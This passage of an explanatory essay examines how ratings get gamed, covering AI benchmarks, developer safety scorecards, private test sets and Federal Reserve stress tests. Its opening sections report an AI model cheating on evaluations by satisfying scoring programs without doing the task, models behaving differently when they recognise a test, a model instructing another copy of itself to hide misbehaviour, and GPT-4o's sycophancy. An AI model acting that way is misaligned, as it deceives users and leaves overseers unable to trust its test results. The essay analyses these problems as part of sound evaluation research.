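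METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

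Code can pass a fair test without gaming it and still be unusable. In a study published three months earlier, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written corrections for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

They also reviewed 47 human corrections that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval received an adjusted rate of 50%.

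Even after this adjustment, approval rates were 24 percentage points lower on average than the benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written code that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected only to its style or quality, but in other cases the code broke something else or didn't fix the original fault.

This gap could exist without score inflation. The tests never covered readability or a project's conventions, so the score would have been a partial measure of useful code even if no developer had tried to raise it. Scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than approval rates, which would suggest some inflation, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

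The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments from maintainers. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Tests can also miss problems that become obvious after a model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy.

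OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. The trial was a poor second test because users' reactions measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both.

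Test results can also mislead if a model can tell when it is being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaved better during tests, the results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Nursing home inspections have a similar problem, since payroll records showed that homes had more staff around the time of inspections.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it has an incentive to, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. If further training raises that 80% to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though the model's behaviour in use hasn't improved.

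METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and describes the model's situational awareness as substantial. METR did not report that this awareness made the model behave better, and the model's frequent cheating suggests that it wasn't hiding much. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the open misbehaviour and shared information about it, because that suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.

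OpenAI reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worries that later models might misbehave less often in tests because training has taught them to avoid detection, rather than because they are safer. It argues that a conventional evaluation before release can't distinguish between these explanations, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

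### The condition behind each case

| Case | Condition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests require details that the description omits, and models have seen the solutions |
| SWE-bench Pro | Some tests demand unstated details, and others let incomplete solutions pass |
| GSM8k | Models have seen the questions and are too weak to solve similar ones equally well |
| ImageNet, where the ranking held up | Researchers could fit the test images only indirectly |
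| MMLU | Some models have practised the type of task more than others |
| Chatbot Arena | Developers test many versions and choose which one to publish |
| τ-bench and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | An agent can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task |
| Maintainers' reviews | Tests cover only part of what makes code acceptable |
| GPT-4o | The training signal and the checks before release have the same blind spot |
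| Evaluation awareness | A model can distinguish a test from ordinary use and has learned to behave differently |

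## Scoring AI developers on their safety practices

A model's benchmark score doesn't show whether the company behind the model has someone with the authority to stop a release, or whether staff can safely report a danger, so several groups grade the companies themselves. These groups rely mostly on what the companies publish, which creates the same problem as ranking universities on their own figures.

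The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index of how much developers disclose, which began in 2023 and is based at Stanford University. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

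| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | Safety frameworks study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Safety practices of 9 companies | Disclosures by 13 companies | Written frameworks of 12 companies |
| Criteria | 37, in six domains | 100, in three domains | 65, in four dimensions |
| Weights | Reviewers decide within each domain; domains count equally | One point per criterion | Fixed weights; dimensions count equally |
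| Scorers | Seven outside experts | Two researchers for each criterion, who then hear the company's response | SaferAI researchers |
| Highest result | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 of 100 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle result | D− (median) | 41 (average) | 18% (median) |
| Lowest result | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |

### Commitments on paper

Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a promise that a company "will" do something than for a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

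A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest for risk governance, which includes internal audit and decision-making. The median there is 20%, and a company that combined the best existing provisions would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues think that closing the overall gap could make AI substantially safer, if better frameworks are associated with lower risk. But a company could raise its score by copying another's paragraph on internal audit, even if it had not yet hired an auditor.

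Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could promise extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, then set that level too high to matter. They also don't check whether companies keep their promises. They report that xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model and its test results.

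This case shows that a written commitment can overstate what a company does, but not that xAI made the commitment to get a better score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that public assessment may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation, but this is conjecture.

Help from the raters could also raise a score. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 may now manage risk better, or it may only have a document that fits the criteria better, and the score would be the same either way. Conversely, a careful company that writes little down will get a low score.

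The law may discourage firm promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company takes less legal risk by writing "may consider" instead of "will", even though the vaguer wording lowers its score. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria. These rules make the frameworks more important, but a requirement to produce a framework does not by itself require a developer to let an outside auditor check it.

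### Points for disclosure

The Transparency Index measures disclosure, so a company that publishes more to score better isn't gaming it, provided the information is useful. Wan and colleagues admit that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful. One criterion asked only for a clear description of several capabilities, which could be as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition asks for the specific abilities that the developer tried to improve in the later stages of training. Vague descriptions earned undeserved points under the earlier criterion, but developers may have written them for reasons unrelated to the index.

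A company can earn some points without revealing the figure it was asked for. For example, a developer that rents computers and doesn't know how much energy they used gets the point if it admits this and names the supplier. That is fair to the developer, but the public still doesn't learn how much energy the model took.

Companies also gain from replying to their provisional results. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies replied, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. Some replies corrected the researchers' mistakes and others added information. Both kinds of reply make the final score more accurate, but a company without the staff to reply will look more secretive than it is.

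The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. For the 2025 scores, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 criteria unchanged, made some of the others stricter and assessed a different set of companies. They describe the fall as a reversal of earlier progress, but these changes may explain part of it. Scores also fell when the school district that Koretz and his colleagues studied switched to a new test. Some companies did stop disclosing particular facts, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

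No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. Outsiders would need that information to judge how much the overlap has inflated a benchmark score.

### Signatures, surveys and judgement

The Future of Life Institute collects public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sends each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. Experts then grade the domains they know best, from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The Institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

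Half of the ten criteria for information sharing concern voluntary acts:

- reporting to the G7 group of countries
- signing the European code of practice
- signing the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul
- answering the Institute's survey
- endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable

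A company could answer the survey and sign the statement without changing how it builds or tests a model. Nobody can calculate how much this would add to its score, because the reviewers choose their own weights, but near a cut-off a small gain could change the grade. xAI's overall score was 0.65, and a D− starts at 0.7. A third of a letter grade more in one domain would have added 0.05 and raised its F to a D−.

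xAI did not answer the survey in 2026, although it had done so before, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers may have contributed, but the Institute also found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as building a substantial safety team, would take more than modest effort and probably reduce risk. Others, such as publicising a whistleblowing policy, require only a document.

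The reviewers can consider whether a company's conduct matches such a document. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but the Institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A fixed checklist of policies would have missed this. Like bank examiners, the reviewers can use their judgement, which makes the grades harder to game but can also make them less consistent. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagree.

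An average can also stay the same or rise while something important gets worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Yet Anthropic's overall grade remained C+, and Meta's rose from D to D+. The 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic also predates this change, because they scored its May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

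All three scorecards place Anthropic above OpenAI and xAI below both, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent assessments would give. The scorers read many of the same documents, and the Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for one of the six domains.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Benchmark results make up part of the Institute's grade for current harms. A company can improve its results on some safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

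They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score, which combined its results on ordinary benchmarks such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then calculated how closely these scores matched the models' ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
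| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

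For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a larger model would usually score higher on them without any safety work.

The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it also rewards accuracy itself. It is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose Model P is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model Q is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence, so its score is 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Q gets the better score although only Q is overconfident. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy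 had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure of the confidence error alone.

They also give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results from one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. The questions in that part have answers that are clear from the text. BBQ includes them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and scores on them have a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

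The improvement can be real even when its correlation with capability is high. People who rely on a model are safer if it repeats fewer misconceptions. But the company can't cite the improvement as evidence of extra safety work, and the same growth in capability can make the model more useful to someone planning an attack.

Later studies found a weaker link, though for different tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines whether models tend to choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that the correlation between capability and results on a misalignment test was −0.45 for the first 21 models and 0.07 for 19 newer ones. The estimate for all 40 was −0.16, but its uncertainty range included the original result. Models of similar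 capability from different companies also differed in safety.

These results show that a correlation found in one group of models may not hold for the next. They don't contradict Ren and colleagues, who had already found that scores on tests of behaviour were less likely to rise with capability than scores on tests of knowledge.

Low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee a good safety test either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models similarly, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. This may be because safety concepts have many parts. Even so, a company could choose the benchmark on which it looks best and describe the result with the same word as its competitors.

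A safety score may also depend on something outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 only because a filter blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. The filter protects the public service, so this isn't necessarily gaming, but the score doesn't show how the models would behave without it.

### What scorecards add, and what nobody has tested

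The best defence of public scorecards is that they lead companies to disclose information they otherwise would not. For the 2024 Transparency Index, companies had to submit reports instead of waiting for researchers to search their websites. Every company assessed in both years disclosed something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 criteria. For three developers, the new information accounted for roughly half their points. Companies disclosed it in reports written for the index, so the index very probably caused the disclosure.

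The effect may not last. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 but only seven in 2025, and the researchers had to compile reports for six others themselves.

More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents, and Stelling and colleagues don't test their assumption about frameworks and risk. The Institute already counts serious incidents in its grades, so comparing the grades with those same incidents would be circular. A fair test would compare grades with later incidents and adjust for how many people use each company's models. It would also need incident records that don't depend on a company's openness. Otherwise the most honest companies would look the most dangerous, just as nursing homes that report more of their falls could look less safe.

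Even then, with only nine companies, a rank correlation of 0.6 between grades and later incidents, in the expected direction, would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Auditors with inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety claims using non-public information. Depending on the audit, this could include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor could find out whether a company had carried out the evaluations it promised in its framework, which someone scoring only the framework can't do.

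They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- *AAL-1* corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the most capable.
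- *AAL-2* requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- *AAL-3* and *AAL-4* require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

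Audits can fail too. A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one and can often influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, choose their own criteria and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new model version can make a finding misleading within days.

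Auditors with inside access would still need to use judgement. Bank examiners see confidential information, but they disagree with one another and can be too lenient. If an auditor reported only a pass or a level, companies would have a new grade to aim for. Brundage and colleagues want the published report to also include the audit's scope, reasoning and recommendations, so that readers can see what the auditor checked.

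## Publishing or withholding the criteria

If rated parties work towards whatever counts in their grade, a rater could withhold its criteria so that they don't know what to target. An education department could refuse to say which topics the next test will cover, and a bank supervisor could keep its loss models secret. This goes further than the secrecy around CAMELS ratings, which are confidential but based on published criteria.

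### Concealed weights

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled an employer who conceals how much each of a worker's two tasks will count towards pay. The employer wants both tasks done, but only the worker knows which is easier.

Suppose a teacher has 10 spare hours to divide between reading and writing, and finds reading slightly easier to teach. If the school pays $100 for each hour's worth of progress in either subject, the teacher spends all 10 hours on reading. Now suppose the school pays $200 an hour for only one subject, and tosses a coin after the lessons to choose which. Ten hours of reading would earn $2,000 or nothing, whereas an even split would earn $1,000 for certain. The average is the same, so a teacher who dislikes risk splits the time, while one who doesn't mind risk still teaches only reading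 because it is easier.

Concealment can also make the teacher's pay riskier. Test scores contain errors, and after the coin toss all the teacher's pay depends on one score instead of two. If the errors in the two scores are independent and equally large, they make the teacher's pay vary about 40% more than before. The school would have to pay extra to compensate. Ederer and his colleagues find that concealment is more likely to be worthwhile when measurement errors are small or closely correlated. It is also more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done together, or when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

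### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams studied secret stress-test models in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). They agree that secrecy deters gaming, but show that it can also deter investments that would benefit society. A bank may pass up a sound investment if it can't predict whether that investment will fail the test.

The following numbers are invented. Banks are considering 100 sound investments, each worth $1 million to society, and 100 unsound ones that would each cost society $3 million. The supervisor's model would pass 80 of the sound investments and 10 of the unsound ones. Banks know which investments are sound, but they can tell which ones the model will pass only if the supervisor publishes it. A bank earns $4 million from an investment that passes. If an investment fails, the bank has to abandon it and pay a penalty, and the disruption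 costs society $0.5 million.

| Policy | Penalty for failing | Sound investments tried | Unsound investments tried | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | Any | 80 | 10 | $50m |
| Secret model | $0.2m | 100 | 100 | −$5m |
| Secret model | $10m | 100 | 0 | $70m |
| Secret model | $20m | 0 | 0 | $0 |

With a penalty of $10 million, secrecy is better than publication because banks no longer know which unsound investments would pass. At $20 million, a 20% chance of failing is enough to deter them from sound investments too. At $0.2 million, they try every investment and hope it passes. Leitner and Williams reach a similar conclusion: when failing a bank is costly for society, secrecy can be the worse policy if the bank's own cost of failing is either very high or very low. They also find that a supervisor who can choose the pass mark does better to publish the model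 if the supervisor is uncertain enough about what the banks are like.

### Tests that the evaluator doesn't have

Both of those models assume that the rater can measure, or at least model, everything it cares about. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask what an evaluator of AI systems can do about abilities it has no test for. A developer may know about dangers or uses of its system that the evaluator has never considered, and may have private tests for them.

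Their game has three stages:

1. The evaluator announces a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks from those it has.
2. The developer, knowing both but not necessarily the evaluator's tasks, chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants high average performance across all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by their importance.

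If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list that leaves something out, there is a possible world where the developer's choice is not the best one for society. Their proof adds a very important unlisted task that the highest-scoring model does badly. This is a worst case, so a fixed list can still work well if getting better at the listed tasks also makes the model better at the missing ones.

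Their alternative is to draw one task at random from a private collection and use the result as the score. A developer who knew the whole collection and cared only about the average score would prepare for exactly that collection, as if the evaluator had published it. The random draw therefore broadens the developer's preparation only if the developer thinks the collection may contain tasks that aren't actually in it.

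Suppose four skills matter equally and the evaluator can test only two. A developer divides 100 units of training effort among the skills, and the score on each skill is ten times the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Developer's belief about the draw | Effort on each testable skill | Effort on each other skill | Score on the evaluator's tests | Average over all four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
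| Only the two testable skills can come up | 50 | 0 | 71 | 35 |
| 40% chance for each testable skill, 10% for each of the others | 47 | 3 | 69 | 43 |
| All four are equally likely | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

The developer with the broadest belief about the criteria builds the best model but gets the lowest score. An evaluator who judged secrecy by these scores would think it had made models worse.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much society can lose under the random draw:

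loss ≤ 4B · TV(µ, π̃)

Here µ is the set of weights society puts on the tasks, and π̃ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance, the share of one set of weights that would have to move to turn it into the other. B is the most that changing the model can change the score on any task. The loss is small if the developer expects the test to resemble what society needs, and zero if the two match exactly.

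The limit is loose. In the middle row of the table, TV is 0.3 and B is 100 points, so the limit is 120 points, but the actual loss is about 7. Since no loss can exceed 100 points, the formula is informative only when TV is below 0.25. An evaluator can't check whether it is, because nobody can observe a developer's beliefs.

### Each published score leaks information

A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. An evaluator can average over more tasks, but revealing them shows developers what is in its task collection. Truong and colleagues assume that a developer starts with accurate beliefs about what society needs, then shifts them towards what it sees the evaluator test. If there are N tasks in total and the developer has seen m of them drawn, those draws have a weight of m/(m + N) in its updated belief.

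Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, results on individual tasks vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, and the evaluator publishes a new score every week.

| Tasks revealed each week | Typical error in a weekly score | Weight of observed tasks in the developer's belief after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 5% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 21% |
| 250 | 2.5 points | 57% |

Developers therefore learn to specialise sooner when scores are accurate. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the resulting loss, so it doesn't prove that the loss must grow. A developer may also see many tasks without learning to do better on them.

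The evaluator can counter the leak by learning what its collection lacks, through user reports and audits of neglected languages or skills. If it keeps adding what is missing, developers' old observations go out of date, so the evaluator can safely reveal more tasks in each round.

Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal. With 10,000 tasks, the same variation and a tenth of the test's weight moved towards gaps each week, the formula gives about 13 tasks. That would leave a typical error of 11 points, and few users would trust a leaderboard that noisy. The formula counts a unit of variance (on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1) and a unit of lost alignment as equally bad, so an evaluator with other priorities would choose a different number.

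### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. They estimated how much each question draws on eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. They then simulated an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knew only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The developer's model could improve at one skill only by getting worse at others.

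When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer specialised in the four known skills, and publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't help. When the evaluator instead drew tasks at random from a private collection, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. Developers who knew about fewer skills gained less.

Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds of scoring. If the evaluator never corrected its collection, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss peaked and then declined. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

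The simulation used real questions and answers, but it represented the developer with a formula that followed the theory's assumptions. It can therefore show how large the effects are in a plausible setting, but not whether a real company would broaden its training when faced with a private test.

### Private and rotating test sets

Some AI evaluators already withhold or replace their questions. LiveBench updates its tasks monthly using recent sources, so a model can't have memorised all the answers. But practising a familiar type of question still helps, even when the questions are new. In Truong and colleagues' terms, an evaluator has to change which skills it tests as well as the questions. This is slow work. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

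Another option is to withhold part of the result. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when an entry beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. Competitors then learn less about the hidden test from each attempt. This protects the accuracy of the ranking, but the ranking still doesn't reflect skills that the test omits.

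The value of a private test also depends on who can see it. An evaluator who runs one on a company's own servers sends the company the questions. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a private set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI was also preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had, and its competitors lacked the equal access that a public test would have given them.

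### The Federal Reserve's proposal to publish

Every year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how far each large US bank's capital would fall in a hypothetical recession. Since 2020 the result has helped determine each bank's *stress capital buffer*, extra capital that it must hold. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9.5%, and it plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3%. If the bank has $500 billion of those assets, an estimated fall half a percentage point smaller would reduce the capital it must hold by $2.5 billion.

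The Federal Reserve had described its stress test models only in general terms. Bank groups sued over this in December 2024. They complained that opaque models led to volatile results (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Board proposed to publish nearly everything about the models. It released the equations, variables and coefficients of the 21 component models described in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Under the proposal, the Board would also publish the proposed recession scenario for comment each year, and would invite comments before making any model change that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1.

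The Board gave four reasons for publishing. Publication would make it more accountable and increase confidence that the tests are fair. Academics, analysts and banks could find mistakes in the models. Banks could plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their capital requirements. And investors could better judge each bank's risks.

Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model projects losses of 5% on each of two types of loan in a recession, but a bank's own analysis projects 8% on one of them. If the bank moves $10 billion from the other type into the riskier one, its test result stays the same, although it now expects to lose $300 million more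 in a recession. If many banks find the same gap, they will all hold the same asset whose risk the model underestimates.

He also expects window dressing, including temporary hedges that a bank couldn't maintain in a real crisis. Banks that can calculate their results in advance may keep a smaller cushion above the requirement and put less effort into their own risk management. The Board can't easily reverse the decision, because it can't "un-disclose" a model that banks have already studied.

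Barr objects to public comments because banks have a reason to report errors that raise their requirements and to keep quiet about errors that lower them. Suppose the models contain ten errors, five that each raise the average buffer by 0.1 percentage points and five that each lower it by the same amount, so that the average buffer is right. If banks report the five that raise it and the Board corrects those, the models contain half as many errors, but the average buffer is now 0.5 percentage points too low. Academics might report the rest, though they have less at stake and fewer staff.

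Barr calculated that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Board expected changes to its model of bank revenue to offset most of this. He doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model relies on banks' own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. This part of the dispute is about how strict the models are, not whether to publish them, since the Board could have published stricter ones.

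### What the Board adopted in 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, so that new ones would come from models that reflected public comments. Governor Lisa Cook (2026) supported the freeze for another reason, explaining in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the Board had released the draft scenario before the date on which it would measure the banks' balance sheets. This gave banks "a window to change their answers to score better", for instance by reshuffling their securities. Freezing the buffers removed most of the reward for doing so. Barr objected that the frozen buffers were out of date.

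All 32 banks passed that year's test. The pass rate is poor evidence of whether banks will game a published test, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had already announced that the results would not affect capital requirements.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board adopted final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. Barr voted against. The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two most recent results.

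The Board expects the package to cut year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging each year's result with the previous year's could achieve most of this without any disclosure, since it halves the typical year-to-year change if a bank's results vary independently around a steady level. Accountability and accuracy are therefore stronger reasons than stability for publishing the models.

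Parts of the new design make gaming harder. The 2025 proposal moved the date for measuring balance sheets from December 31 to September 30, about two weeks before the Board has to release the draft scenario. It also let the Board choose the date for measuring trading positions and announce it only afterward. The final rules also adjust the calendar, and if they keep these dates, banks will no longer have the window that worried Cook. But the models change little from year to year, so a bank can still choose long-term investments whose risk the models underestimate.

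### What secrecy costs

Secrecy protects test questions, but it also hides errors. OpenAI's auditors could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. If an error in a secret model makes a bank's buffer too high, the bank can see that the result is surprising but can't show what is wrong. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks are harder to audit and less accountable to the public.

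Secrecy may also favor banks that have hired former supervisors or taken the same test for many years, because they can work out more about the models than a newcomer can. Publishing the models removes that advantage, although large banks have more staff to exploit what they read.

Secrecy also deprives honest parties being rated of guidance. In *ImpossibleBench*, one of the few direct experiments on withholding criteria, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered honest scores. A rater can reduce this harm by publishing what it wants and withholding only the questions. A school that knows its pupils must learn all 100 topics has enough guidance, even if it doesn't know which 40 will be tested.

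This works less well for a stress test, because the model is itself the claim about which assets are dangerous. *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* summarises Barr's alternative, which is to stop the test from determining capital requirements in most cases. Ordinary regulation would set them instead, and supervisors could keep changing the test to look for new dangers. Banks would have less reason to game the test and a weaker claim to see the models. They would also have less reason to fear a bad result, and capital requirements set without the test would be less sensitive to each bank's risks. Cook prefers to keep a test that affects capital and add exploratory scenarios that don't.

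The 2027 test will be the first in which published models set capital requirements. The largest banks also have to run their own stress tests, so supervisors could check Barr's main prediction by looking at which assets banks buy. If he is right, holdings should grow fastest where the banks' own models predict larger losses than the Federal Reserve's. A bank could hide this by lowering its own estimates, so supervisors would also need to track how those estimates change.
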